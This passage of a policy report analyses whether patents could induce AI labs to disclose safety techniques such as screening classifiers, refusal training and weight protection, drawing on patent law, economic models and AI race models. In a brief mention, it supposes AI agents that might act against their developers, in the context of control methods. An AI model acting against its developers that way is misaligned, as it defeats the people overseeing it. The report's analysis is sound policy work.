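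The lab's own paper can also defeat its application. The one-year grace period in the United States covers disclosures by the inventors and by people who learned of the technique from them, but not a rival's independent publication of the same technique if it came first. Inventors who publish before the rival get some protection, but the USPTO interprets it narrowly, so a rival's variation on the technique can still count against the application.

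Europe has almost no grace period. Anything the public could read before the filing date counts against a patent application, including the inventor's own paper, with narrow exceptions for abuses such as a breach of confidence and for certain official exhibitions. Anthropic's first classifier paper therefore ended the company's chance of a European patent on the design it described, unless the company had already applied for one. A lab that wants patents in both the US and Europe has to file before publishing. This may delay a researcher only briefly, since a lawyer can quickly file a provisional application, which reserves a date while the lab prepares the full one.

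Selling products made by a secret process can also end the right to patent that process, and the US rule is stricter than Europe's. In *Celanese v. International Trade Commission* (2024), the Federal Circuit considered a company that had sold an artificial sweetener made by a secret process for more than a year before applying for a patent. The company lost its patent claims on the process, even though the sales had not revealed it. The same principle probably applies to a lab that has used a secret training method to build a chatbot and sold access to the chatbot for more than a year. If so, ordinary US patents cannot get labs to publish the techniques they have used secretly for longest, because labs can no longer patent them. A legislature that wanted those techniques published would have to make an exception. In Europe, the owner of a secret process can generally still patent it after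 selling the product, provided outsiders cannot work out the process from the product.

### What the specification has to teach

*Amgen* makes broad claims on safety techniques risky. The Supreme Court compared Amgen's antibody claims to those in an 1895 case about light bulbs. Two of Thomas Edison's rivals had made a filament from carbonised paper and claimed the use of every fibrous or textile material. Edison's team tested thousands of plant materials and found that most did not work, so the Court refused to let the rivals patent the whole category.

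Under *Amgen*, it may be enough for a specification to describe some examples if it also identifies a quality shared by the whole class that lets a skilled reader find the rest. A lab might meet this standard for a method with a clear formula by explaining how to weight the errors, giving the range over which the settings work, and reporting results for several sizes of model. It would have much more difficulty with a data mix found by trial and error, because the researchers may not know why that mix works or whether it would suit another model.

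Narrower claims need less explanation, and US courts have long been lenient about software. The Federal Circuit held in *Fonar v. General Electric* (1997) that an inventor usually need not publish source code, because an ordinary programmer can write it once the specification explains what the program must do. By analogy, a lab could probably enable a narrow training method without releasing its data or weights, so long as a competent team could assemble suitable data. Applicants must also describe the best way they know to carry out the invention, which might include the best data mix, but since 2011 courts have been unable to cancel a patent for omitting it.

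European examiners have sometimes asked for more detail. In 2020 an appeal board at the European Patent Office rejected, for insufficient disclosure, an application that used a neural network to estimate how much blood a patient's heart pumps. The applicant had written that the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes and conditions, but not which data would work. A lab that described its harmful and harmless examples that loosely could meet the same objection.

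Patent law addresses a similar gap in biology. When a written description isn't enough for others to reproduce a microorganism, the inventor can deposit a sample in a recognised collection, and other scientists can obtain it once the patent is granted. No such arrangement exists for model weights or training data.

### Detecting a rival's use

Some kinds of screening classifier are the easiest techniques to catch a rival using. If a chatbot begins an answer and stops partway through, a user can infer that something is checking the output as the model writes it. But outsiders cannot see whether a probe chose which conversations to escalate, or how much weight each of the two scores received. Methods for making a model refuse requests and for protecting its weights are even harder to detect from outside, and a company that settled a patent dispute by revealing how it guards its weights would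 make them easier to steal.

A patent owner who sues can force a rival to hand over internal documents, but US court rules require the owner to have a reasonable basis for the accusation before filing. That basis would often come from the rival's own publications. For example, OpenAI described its two-stage filter in a technical report, which a patent owner could compare with the patent's claims. A lab that said nothing about its safeguards would be much harder to sue. Patents on safety techniques could therefore be enforced mostly against labs that are open about what they do, giving those labs a new reason to publish less.

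To pass the eligibility test, the lawyers who write the claims should claim the specific internal steps that make the technique better, but to catch infringers they should claim something outsiders can observe, such as stopping an answer when a second model objects. A claim on the visible behaviour alone is much broader, so an examiner is more likely to find that it is abstract or that someone has done it before. A lab can include both kinds of claim in one patent, but the courts may uphold only the claims on internal steps, which the lab may be unable to enforce because outsiders can't observe those steps.

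### Borders and earlier users

A rival can avoid a US patent on a training method by training abroad. US law bars companies from importing goods made abroad with a patented process, but the Federal Circuit decided in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) that this rule covers only physical goods, not information. Model weights are a list of numbers, so they probably count as information. A company with data centres in several countries could therefore train a model in one where the lab has no patent and then serve it to American customers. A patent on a classifier is a little harder to avoid this way, because a claim on a whole system can sometimes cover a service that customers use from the United States, even if part of the equipment is abroad.

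A lab that was already using a technique in secret has a defence against an infringement claim if it used the technique commercially in the United States, in good faith, for at least a year before the patent owner filed. If the owner published first and relied on the grace period, the year is counted back from that publication instead. The lab must prove its earlier use by clear and convincing evidence, and it cannot sell the defence separately from the business that used the technique.

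Suppose one lab files on a classifier in January 2027 without publishing it first. A rival that put the same classifier into its product in December 2025 can keep using it under the prior-use defence. A rival that invented the classifier independently but first used it in March 2026 cannot rely on the defence, because it had used it for only ten months before the filing. Its secret use would not normally invalidate the patent either. Labs often arrive at similar methods within months of one another, so the one-year requirement would leave many independent inventors open to infringement claims. The defence also gives a lab that has used a technique secretly for years less reason to disclose it, since the lab has little to fear from a later patent.

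### From filing to grant

The USPTO has recently averaged somewhat under two years before an examiner's first substantive response, and a little over two years before a final decision. Suppose Anthropic had filed a US application on its first classifier system in January 2025, the month it published the paper. With ordinary examination at that pace, the dates would be roughly these:

| Date | Stage of the hypothetical application |
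|---|---|
| January 2025 | Anthropic files |
| January 2026 | Last chance to file abroad and keep the original date |
| July 2026 | The USPTO publishes the specification |
| Late 2026 | The examiner sends a first response |
| Spring 2027 | The patent issues, if the examiner accepts the claims |
| January 2045 | The patent expires |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, all before the patent application on its first classifier system would have been published. Cunningham and colleagues described that system's successor in January 2026, six months before the application's publication and more than a year before the likely grant. Other developers would have learned about the first system from Anthropic's paper long before they could have read the application.

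A difficult case takes much longer. DeepMind's US application in *Desjardins* dates from early 2019 and was still pending in September 2025. For an extra fee, an applicant can request prioritised examination, in which the USPTO aims to reach a final decision within about a year. A patent granted that quickly also becomes public sooner, since the USPTO publishes every patent it grants unless secrecy rules prevent it.

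The slow schedule makes the patent less valuable as well as less informative. The owner cannot sue until the patent issues. It may then recover a reasonable royalty for use between publication and issue, but only from those who actually knew of the application, and only if the claims hardly changed during examination. If the technique is obsolete by the time the patent issues, the remaining eighteen years of protection have little value. Methods that stay useful across many generations of models, such as ways of encrypting weights, suit the patent system better than a recipe tuned to one model. Even an owner who wins a lawsuit may receive money instead of an order to stop the infringement.

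### Applications that stay secret

A lab that promises not to file abroad can keep its application unpublished until grant, but it must request this when it files. If it later files abroad, it must tell the USPTO within 45 days or lose the application. Keeping the application unpublished also means giving up the possible royalty for the period before grant.

A non-publication request lets a lab see which claims the examiner will accept before it discloses its technique. If the claims are too narrow to be useful, the lab can abandon the application, and the patent office never publishes the specification. A lab that pays for prioritised examination may be able to do the same without the request, because the decision can arrive before the application is due to be published at eighteen months. Both routes make applying less risky for the lab, but the public learns nothing from the applications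 that fail. A legislature designing patent-like protection would have to decide whether to close these routes.

The government can also suppress an application. Under a 1951 law, defence agencies can inspect applications whose publication might harm national security. If an agency finds that publication would do so, the USPTO must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it for as long as it believes the danger remains. Several thousand orders are in force at any time, most of them renewals. An inventor who breaks an order can lose the application and face prosecution. Inventors can seek compensation if they comply. The practice grew out of much broader secrecy orders during the Second World War.

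Most safety techniques are unlikely to attract a secrecy order, and once a lab has published a paper on a technique, the government has little left to protect. Orders are more likely for methods of defending model weights against foreign intelligence services, or for classifiers whose specifications detail the steps in making a weapon that they detect. A lab that filed on one of these intending to share it could be forbidden to describe it to other developers.

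## Economic models of the choice between patenting and secrecy

A lab that applies for a patent on a safety technique eventually discloses it in exchange for a right that is granted about two years after filing and may be hard to enforce. Economists have modelled this choice since the 1980s. Their models are about firms in general rather than AI labs, but they help predict which inventions would be disclosed under a patent system.

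### What a patent tells rivals

Horstmann, MacDonald and Slivinski (1985), in *Patents as Information Transfer Mechanisms*, modelled a firm that knows more than its rivals about how much they could earn by entering its market. A patent stops copying, but a rival may still be able to sell something similar that falls outside the claims. Rivals see whether the firm has filed and then decide whether to enter. Harter, in *The propensity to patent with differentiated products*, describes the main idea as a worry that outsiders will infer from a patent that an invention is profitable. If the firm patented everything worth copying, its rivals could tell from its patents which markets to enter, so in the model it patents only some of its inventions.

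This worry is probably minor for screening classifiers, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly that they use them. It matters more for a technique that nobody suspects a lab of using.

Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, let the firm choose how much to reveal as well as whether to patent. In their model, two firms sell the same product, and one of them has found a cheaper way to make it. Only that firm knows how much cheaper. The rival can use whatever the innovator reveals or keep the old process. If it uses a patented process, it expects to pay a share *g* of its revenue in damages:

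g = probability that a court finds infringement × royalty rate

Revealing more of the process lowers the rival's costs, which hurts the innovator. But it also proves the innovator's costs are low, because a firm can't explain a process it doesn't have. A rival that knows it faces a low-cost competitor will produce less, so the innovator has a reason to reveal some of the process even without a patent.

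Suppose that the old process costs $100 per unit, that nobody would pay more than $150 for the product, and that *g* is 0.2. Anton and Yao's formulas then give these results for three sizes of invention:

| Innovator's new cost | What the innovator does | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | Patents the process and explains all of it | Keeps the old process to avoid damages |
| $60 | Patents the process and explains part of it | Copies that part, gets its cost down to $72 and risks damages |
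| $20 | Files no patent and explains part of the process | Copies that part freely and gets its cost down to $74 |

A rival won't risk a lawsuit to copy a small saving, so the innovator can safely explain it in full. If the invention is medium-sized, the rival copies it and pays damages, which work like a licence fee. Once the new cost falls below about $32, the innovator earns more from its cost advantage than from damages, so it gives up the patent to reveal less. The innovator in the last row teaches its rival only about a third of what it has learned. If *g* were close to 1, all three innovators would patent and explain everything.

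When a technique's use is hard to detect, *g* is low, and the model predicts that patents would get labs to disclose modest improvements while the biggest advances stayed mostly secret. The model best fits techniques that reduce costs, such as the probe that made Anthropic's classifiers cheaper to run.

Anton and Yao's example of a big secret is Ford's moving assembly line. Between 1913 and 1915 Ford let journalists describe its unpatented methods, and one series of articles became a 440-page book, but readers still couldn't reproduce the whole system. Anton and Yao suggest that Ford wanted competitors to know how low its costs were. Hall, Helmers and colleagues (2014), in *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property*, doubt that Ford could have patented the assembly line, because it was mainly a way of organising work.

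A bigger problem is that the rival in this model does no research, so the innovator never has to fear that someone else will patent the same invention first. Hall and colleagues describe a 2011 model by Mosel in which both firms do research, filing costs money and a patent reveals everything. The result is the opposite, as firms patent large inventions and keep small ones secret because they aren't worth the fees. Hall and colleagues think this is closer to what firms do. It would also make a disclosure bargain more promising, although the many small adjustments to training recipes would still go unpublished.

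### Patents as a contract for disclosure

Most economists who study patents ask whether they encourage research. Denicolò and Franzoni (2003), in *The contract theory of patents*, set that question aside by assuming that inventions arrive by luck. An inventor in their model already has the invention and would keep it secret if there were no patents, so disclosure is the only benefit society can get from a patent. The model suits this report's question well because the proposal is meant to get labs to publish techniques they already have.

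If others can easily duplicate an invention, a secret won't last, so even a short patent is attractive to the inventor. An inventor whose work is hard to duplicate will disclose it only in return for a long patent. A legislature can't set a separate term for each invention, so it has to choose one for all of them.

Suppose one lab would publish its technique in return for three years of protection, a second would want eight, and a third would want thirty. An eight-year term would get the first two labs to publish, but it would give the first lab five more years than it needed. During those years, other developers may have to pay for the technique or do without it. A thirty-year term would get the third lab to publish too, but it would give the first lab 27 more years than it needed and the second lab 22 more.

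Denicolò and Franzoni conclude that society gains from disclosure when the inventor is nearly indifferent between a patent and secrecy, and that a uniform patent term overprotects inventions that are easier to duplicate. The best term is longer than zero but shorter for large inventions. They also find that disclosure is worth less when market competition is fierce, so patents should then cover a smaller share of inventions.

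Denicolò and Franzoni's later paper, *Innovation, Duplication, and the Contract Theory of Patents* (2008), adds the option of selling the secret. An inventor who expects a rival to duplicate a technique can license it to the rival first, which saves the rival the cost of repeating the research. They argue that secrets can reward innovation more efficiently than patents if inventors capture those savings through licensing, but that firms seem to license few trade secrets, which favours patents. A lab could likewise license a safeguard to a few other developers under a confidentiality agreement, without showing it to attackers.

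### When rivals may have the same idea

Kultti, Takalo and Toikka (2007), in *Secrecy versus patenting*, asked why firms patent when many of them say that secrecy protects them better. They answered that a firm often has to choose between patenting an invention and letting a competitor patent it.

Suppose two labs are working on the same problem and each has a 50% chance of solving it. A lab that has the technique to itself earns 100, while two labs that both have it earn 40 each. A secret has an 80% chance of holding, and a patent has only a 60% chance of keeping others out. If both labs file, each has an even chance of getting the patent. A lab that has just succeeded, and doesn't know whether its rival has too, can expect to earn:

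| | If the rival would keep a success secret | If the rival would patent a success |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the technique secret** | 56 | 40 |
| **Patent the technique** | 60 | 45 |

Each lab does better by patenting, whatever its rival does, even though secrecy protects the technique better. Both labs therefore patent and can expect 45 each, instead of the 56 each they could expect if both kept the technique secret. Kultti and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

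In their full model, many innovators find ideas at random, secrets sometimes leak, and inventions become obsolete. The outcome depends mostly on how many innovators succeed with the same idea. If an average of one innovator succeeds per idea, the formulas imply that everyone patents if a patent is at least 58% as protective as secrecy, and nobody does below 37%. Between those values, some innovators patent and others keep identical inventions secret. If the average is only 0.2 innovators per idea, everyone patents only if a patent is at least about 90% as protective as secrecy.

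AI labs recruit from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so they probably have many of the same ideas. That makes patents more attractive than they are in Anton and Yao's model. But Kultti and colleagues also expect inventors to keep a process secret if outsiders can't work it out from the product, which is the case for refusal training and weight protection.

They also point out that a prior-use defence gives inventors less reason to patent, and suggest that abolishing it could make society better off. Abolishing it for safety techniques would be dangerous, because even more labs could lose the right to use safeguards they had built independently.

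### A worked example

None of these models includes the delay before the USPTO publishes an application and grants the patent. A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters when techniques go out of date quickly.

Suppose a technique earns a lab V a year for as long as no rival has it. The lab discounts future income at a rate of 0.1 a year. The technique becomes obsolete at a rate of 0.5 a year, so it lasts two years on average. Rivals rediscover it at a rate of λ a year, and once they do, the lab's advantage is gone. Adding the three rates gives the value of secrecy:

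value of secrecy = V / (0.1 + 0.5 + λ) = V / (0.6 + λ)

If the lab files for a patent, nothing changes for the first 1.5 years, because the application is confidential. The USPTO then publishes it and the lab's advantage disappears. From year 2 the lab has a patent, and with probability *p* it can detect and stop other people's use. The patent also covers rivals who found the technique themselves, so λ no longer matters:

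value of patent from year 2 = p × V × e^(−0.6 × 2) / 0.6 ≈ 0.50 × p × V

In exchange the lab gives up whatever the secret would have earned after the first 1.5 years:

value given up = V × e^(−1.5 × (0.6 + λ)) / (0.6 + λ)

If λ is 1, the lab gives up V × e^(−2.4) / 1.6, or about 0.057V, so filing is the better choice if *p* is greater than 0.057 / 0.50, or about 0.11. If λ is 0.1, the lab gives up V × e^(−1.05) / 0.7, or about 0.50V. That is nearly everything a perfectly enforceable patent would be worth, so *p* would have to be almost 1 for filing to be the better choice.

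The last column of the table gives the probability that the technique is neither obsolete nor known to any rival when the USPTO publishes it:

| λ | Average time to rediscovery | Value given up | Lowest *p* at which filing wins | Chance that publication reveals something new and useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 0.50V | Almost 1 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.17V | 0.35 | 22% |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.06V | 0.11 | 11% |

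The patent bargain gets labs to disclose techniques that rivals would soon have found, and to disclose them late. A lab whose rivals would need ten years to find its technique has the most to teach them, but it won't file unless it is almost certain of catching infringers. A lab whose rivals are a year behind will file even if protection is much weaker, but by the time its application is published, the chance that it contains something both useful and unknown to every rival is only about one in nine. This figure somewhat understates the benefit, since a technique that one rival has found may still be new to the others.

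The calculation leaves out legal fees, which make filing less attractive, and the risk that a rival will patent the technique first. That risk gives labs more reason to file, but mainly on techniques that rivals are about to find anyway.

A legislature could improve on this by requiring the lab to publish on the day it files and granting the exclusive right the same day. The lab would then do better by filing than by keeping the technique secret whenever *p* was greater than 0.6 / (0.6 + λ). For the technique that rivals would take ten years to find, the lowest acceptable *p* would drop to 0.86, and other developers could read about it 18 months earlier. For the technique they would find in a year, it would rise to 0.38, because the lab would lose its 18 months of secrecy. But no examiner could check a patent that quickly, so the right would have to take effect before the examination. Even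 a threshold of 0.86 is far too high for a refusal recipe that rivals can use without being detected.

### What firms report about patents and secrecy

Surveys of firms also show, as the models do, that secrecy often protects better than patents, especially for processes. Hall and colleagues review a 1994 survey of large American manufacturers by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh. As protection, patents scored 35% for new products and 23% for new processes, while secrecy scored 51% for both. Across surveys of this kind, firms said that process patents disclose too much and are easy to invent around.

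Many firms in the 1994 survey patented anyway, for reasons that included blocking competitors, improving their reputation and strengthening their position in negotiations. The first reason fits Kultti and colleagues' account, in which firms file partly because of what rivals might do. A firm that patents to block competitors may have little interest in licensing the invention.

The 2008 Berkeley Patent Survey covered about 1,300 young American technology companies. Biotech firms relied heavily on patents, but most software firms avoided them. When asked why they didn't patent, biotech firms worried more about disclosure than cost, while software firms worried more about cost. Software firms also said that enforcing a patent would be too expensive and that competitors could easily get around it. They considered being first to market their best protection.

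A frontier lab is much richer than those start-ups, so filing fees are unlikely to deter it. The other two complaints still apply. A patent also can't get a product to market faster, and a lab that releases a new model every few months may get most of its protection from being early.

Official statistics show a similar preference for secrecy. In the US government's 2008 survey of businesses, 67% of companies that did research called trade secrets somewhat or very important, and 41% said the same of ordinary patents on inventions. Only 21% applied for a patent that year.

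These numbers depend a good deal on who answers. When Cockburn and Henderson surveyed companies' senior patent lawyers in 2003, half named patents as their company's most valuable intellectual property and 12% named trade secrets. The lawyers also didn't think patents revealed too much, whereas research managers in other surveys often did. A lab's decision about patenting may therefore depend on whom it asks.

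Stated preferences can also differ from behaviour. In Mansfield's 1986 survey of about a hundred American manufacturers, firms in industries where patents mattered little still patented 66% of their patentable inventions. A Canadian survey in 1999 found that companies with inventions new to the world relied more on patents than on secrecy. This is weak evidence against Anton and Yao's prediction that firms keep their largest advances secret, because only new inventions can be patented.

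All of these surveys are older than the current AI industry, and most cover manufacturers whose products competitors could buy and take apart. The software firms in the Berkeley survey are the closest match to AI labs, and they were the least interested in patents.

### Does sharing safety knowledge lower risk?

The models so far measure the benefit of disclosure in lower prices and less duplicated research. A safety technique is meant to prevent accidents and misuse, and sharing one could in principle increase these harms if it encourages competitors to take more risks.

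*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e, called enmity, measures how much the teams hate losing to each other.

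If there are two teams and each knows the other's capability, the team behind will cut corners until a reckless victory is no better for it than letting the leader win. The leader has to be fast enough to stay in front of that threat, which gives

leader's safety level = lead in capability / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%. Publishing a technique that makes the team behind more capable therefore increases the risk. This is a real concern for some safety research, such as training on human feedback, which also made chatbots more useful.

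The model can also show what happens when teams share a technique that improves only safety. Suppose it doubles the safety that a team gets for each unit of speed it gives up, and keep the lead at 0.2 and enmity at 0.8. Solving the race again gives:

| Who has the technique | Chance that the winner's AI is safe |
|---|---|
| Neither team | 25% |
| Only the team behind | 22% |
| Only the leader | 67% |
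| Both teams | 50% |

When only the leader has a safety technique, the team behind minds losing less, because the leader's AI will probably be safe. If the leader shares the technique, winning becomes safer for the team behind too, so it races harder and the leader has to give up some safety to stay ahead. But if the team behind invented the technique, sharing it more than doubles the chance of a safe result, because the leader wins the race and uses it.

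These numbers depend on both teams knowing who is ahead. If nobody knows who will win, sharing has the advantage that the eventual winner will have the technique.

Publication can also reveal how capable a lab is. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. But Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, finds that public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer on balance, unless a small lead is enough to decide it. Rivals who discover they are close may cut safety drastically, but those who discover they are far apart compete less. A patent application is unlikely to have much effect either way, since it describes one technique and is published 18 months after filing.

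Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, looked at when states deploy a dangerous technology before they have learned how to make it safe. A state that is behind holds back until it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or the state isn't very capable, but it may not wait if it is capable and the rivalry is bitter. Making the technology safer can also lead a state to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

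Suppose a developer would refuse to release a system with a 20% risk of causing a disaster but would accept a 5% risk. Sharing a method that lowers the risk to 5% leads the developer to release the system, which raises the risk from zero to 5%. If the developer would have released the system anyway, the same method lowers the risk from 20% to 5%.

Sharing therefore helps most when the recipients would go ahead without the technique, and when the technique doesn't make them much more capable. Screening classifiers fit both conditions well. AI companies already release chatbots to the public, and a filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons doesn't make a chatbot better at other work. In the race models, only the winner's safety matters, but someone looking for help with a weapon can use whichever chatbot is least protected. This makes it more valuable to get good classifiers to the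 developers who are behind.

The case for sharing is weaker when a technique, such as a method for controlling AI agents that might act against their developers, would make companies confident enough to deploy systems they are now holding back. Sharing it would still reduce the total risk if the improvement in safety outweighed the risk from the additional deployment.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leading state shares some of its discoveries with a rival, and the rival agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Each side keeps the deal because breaking it would leave it worse off. When the rewards for being first are high, though, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is within a certain range.

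A patent could support a similar deal between labs. The owner would license a technique only to developers that accept certain limits on what they build. However, a developer that refused the limits could still read the patent's specification and use the technique undetected. If the owner instead kept the technique as a trade secret and shared it by contract, only developers that had accepted the limits would receive it.

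## What surveys and patent texts show about disclosure quality

A rival lab learns a technique from a patent only if someone there finds the patent, is willing to read it, and gets enough out of it to make the technique work. Economic models of patenting mostly assume that rivals learn whatever a specification describes, but many legal scholars think rivals rarely learn techniques this way. Scientists who read patents are less pessimistic, although fewer than half of those in one survey thought the patents they read were reproducible.

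### What researchers get from patents

Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a legal scholar with a doctorate in physics, surveyed 211 researchers in nanotechnology, a field with an active scientific literature. According to her summary for IPWatchdog (2013), 64% of the respondents had read patents. Of those who read them for scientific information rather than to check a legal point, 60% found something useful. Some mentioned recipes for preparing samples that they couldn't find in other published work. One trusted patents more than papers, saying that academics leave out essential steps on purpose.

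Only 38% of the patent readers, or about 51 people, thought the patents they had read were reproducible, which is a poor result given the enablement requirement. But the survey measured readers' opinions, not whether they could reproduce the inventions, and some may have been reading outside their own specialty. Ouellette and several former colleagues also examined particular nanotechnology patents. They found useful information that was missing from the scientific literature, but many of the patents lacked details they thought were needed to reproduce the invention.

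Ouellette also disagrees with scholars who cite the 1994 survey of American manufacturers as evidence that scientists learn little from patents. About half of the respondents called patents moderately or very important as a source of information for a recent project, compared with 62% for scientific publications.

These results probably overstate how well patents would teach AI safety techniques. In a later survey by Ouellette, 37% of researchers in electronics and software said someone had instructed them not to read patents, according to Stanford Law School. They also worried more about legal liability than researchers in biotechnology or chemistry did. In the nanotechnology survey, only three of the 211 respondents seemed to avoid patents because of liability, though a reader commenting on Ouellette's article doubted that people with such worries would admit to them.

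### Why engineers avoid patents

An American court can triple the damages for patent infringement if the infringer acted willfully. To prove that, the patent owner normally has to show that the infringer knew of the patent before the lawsuit. *An Empirical Study* (Sandrik, 2021) puts the median damages award at around $10 million, so tripling it would cost a company another $20 million. For decades, lawyers have therefore told engineers not to read patents.

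Lemley (2007) argued in *Ignoring Patents* that virtually everyone in industries such as information technology ignores patents at every stage of their work. He thought this might be what keeps overly broad patents from crushing innovation. If so, the habit helps a disclosure bargain because patents block fewer developers, but hurts it because they also teach fewer developers. Roin (2005), in *The Disclosure Function of the Patent System (or Lack Thereof)*, had already questioned whether patents spread much knowledge, citing the threat of extra damages.

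Devlin (2010), in *The Misunderstood Function of Disclosure in Patent Law*, argues that there are too many patents to search easily, and that information technology patents are perhaps the most vaguely worded. Devlin isn't very troubled by this, because competitors can learn how many patented inventions work by taking them apart once they are on sale. Competitors could learn little about refusal training or weight protection this way, and Devlin accepts that the patent document matters more for inventions that can't be understood by examining the product.

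Sandrik tested the lawyers' advice against court decisions from 2010 to 2020 and concluded that reading a patent does not, by itself, lead to extra damages. When courts found willful infringement but thought the defendant had acted in good faith, they never increased the damages. They increased damages in 87.5% of the cases where the defendant had directly copied the patent. The study covers only cases that reached a final decision, so it can't show how much the threat of tripled damages adds to private settlements.

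The figure for copying is more worrying for a disclosure bargain than the advice not to read patents. A lab runs little risk by only reading a patent on a screening classifier, but if it then builds the classifier without a licence, it is in much the same position as the defendants who paid extra. Readers who use the safety technique therefore face the most legal risk, unless the owner has agreed to license them or has pledged not to sue.

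A policy of not reading patents may also soon stop protecting companies from findings of willful infringement. Stanford Law School describes a ruling in a virtual reality headset case in which a federal judge in Texas questioned that protection.

### How a patent can satisfy the law and teach little

An applicant wants claims broad enough to cover what rivals do and a specification that helps them as little as possible. *How much do U.S. patents disclose?*, a linguistic study of 1,001 samples of patent text, describes several kinds of vagueness that drafters use to keep competitors from claiming alternatives. Such wording is common in patents, where a screw may be called a "fastening means" and a filter a "module configured to process a signal".

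Anthropic's 2026 classifier paper offers a way to see what is at stake, because Cunningham and colleagues published details that a patent could easily have blurred. The patent wording in this table is hypothetical:

| Method of obfuscation | Detail in the paper | How a patent might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague terms | A linear probe scores numbers that the guarded model has already computed | "A scoring module obtains signals associated with the model" |
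| Breadth without detail | Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens | "The scores may be averaged over any suitable window" |
| Many variants | The final score is 55% probe and 45% classifier | "The first weight may be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 ... or 0.9" |
| Omitted know-how | Recomputing the model's internal numbers is much faster than storing them | Nothing |

Long lists of variants are especially effective at hiding a technique. If a patent lists nine weights, six window lengths and five ways of counting errors, a reader faces 9 × 6 × 5 = 270 combinations without knowing which one the lab uses. This is a nuisance for a small probe, since a team can train many probes with little compute. It is a much bigger obstacle for a refusal recipe if each attempt requires retraining a large model, although a good engineer would not need to try every combination.

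The law does little to prevent this. The duty to include the best version doesn't oblige an applicant to say which version that is, and courts can no longer enforce the duty by cancelling the patent. The USPTO's examiners' manual even recommends some omissions, stating that a patent "preferably omits" what is well known in the field. But an engineer at a frontier lab may consider a way of cleaning training data too ordinary to mention even though a small developer has never heard of it.

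A patent can also describe experiments that nobody has performed. The USPTO permits such "prophetic examples" as long as the applicant writes them in the present or future tense. One granted patent describes a fictional 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer whose tumour shrinks after he takes a plant extract for three years. Real experiments have found the extract extremely toxic.

Freilich (2019), in *Prophetic Patents*, used the rule about tenses to sort 12.3 million examples from 2.2 million American patents and applications in chemistry and biology. At least 17% of the examples were prophetic, and at least 24% of the patents with examples contained a prophetic one. When scientific articles cited a prophetic example, they treated it as work somebody had actually done 99% of the time.

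The study doesn't cover software, and it would miss an applicant who broke the rule by putting an imagined result in the past tense. But a similar problem could easily arise with safety techniques. A specification might state that a classifier "blocks 95% of attacks" before anyone has attacked it, and a developer who mistook this for a test result might rely on a safeguard that doesn't work. Freilich also points out that a prophetic example can stop a later inventor from patenting the same idea, even if the example is wrong and the later inventor is the first to make the idea work. A lab that did the real testing could then be unable to patent its technique.

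### Measuring disclosure from the text

Besides surveying a few hundred readers for their opinions, researchers have tried to assess disclosure in thousands of patents, mostly by measuring how hard the text is to read.

Kong, Dulleck and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic metrics for patent disclosure*, compared patents from universities with patents from companies, expecting universities to have more reason and ability to explain their inventions. Using 64 linguistic measures, they found university patents modestly more readable, by 0.4 standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen university patent would be more readable than a randomly chosen company patent about 61% of the time.

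The gap between universities and companies also remained when the researchers accounted for differences between the inventions, for instance by comparing applications that cite the same earlier patent. An earlier version of the study by Kong and colleagues used 40,949 US applications in three categories, including nanotechnology. The gap was larger among experienced applicants, which suggests that companies learn to write less clearly. Companies that focus on licensing disclosed about 0.3 standard deviations more than other companies. A firm that wants to sell licences has to explain what it is selling, so this finding is an argument for a bargain that requires labs to license their safety techniques.

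Kong and colleagues checked their scores against the judgement of engineering students and against the USPTO's rejections for poor disclosure. Even so, readability is only part of disclosure. A patent can state clearly that the developers trained a model on harmful requests and refusals without giving the right mix, and a patent that is hard to read may still contain everything a specialist needs.

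Some technologies are also hard to explain, even for an honest applicant. *Patent Obfuscation* (2026) uses a large language model to separate the technology's own complexity from complexity the firm added for strategic reasons. This is a clear improvement on readability scores, which can't show whether the firm could have used simpler language. But the model can assess only what is in the patent. If a lab describes a method plainly but leaves out the one setting that makes it work, a measure of needless complexity is unlikely to detect the omission.

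*The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation* (Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) compares patents granted by strict and lenient examiners. Some examiners are much more lenient than others about disclosure, and which one an applicant gets is largely a matter of luck, so differences between the two groups of patents should come mostly from the examiners rather than the inventions. Dyer and colleagues found that lenient examiners granted patents with significantly worse disclosures, and that those patents led to significantly less follow-on innovation.

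The result is good evidence that the quality of disclosure varies within the law and that enforcement affects it, but there are two reasons for caution about what it measures. First, an examiner who is lenient about disclosure may also allow broader claims, which could discourage follow-on work by themselves. Second, applicants can't add new technical content to a specification after filing, so a strict examiner can reject a poorly explained application, or make the applicant narrow its claims to what the specification teaches, but can't have the missing training data added. A legislature that wanted fuller disclosure of safety techniques would have to require it at filing.

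Most patent examiners pay little attention to whether an invention works as described. *Examining Patent Disclosures* (Ouellette and Reinecke, 2026) draws on interviews, public records, and administrative and court decisions. It finds that both examiners and courts concentrate on whether an invention is new. When they raise disclosure, they usually object that part of a claim has no support. Scientific reviewers routinely also ask whether the method was sound or the data analysis correct. Patent examiners have little time, limited training, and weak incentives to do this. Lawsuits rarely correct the errors examiners miss, because technical disputes are hard to resolve before trial and awkward to present during one.

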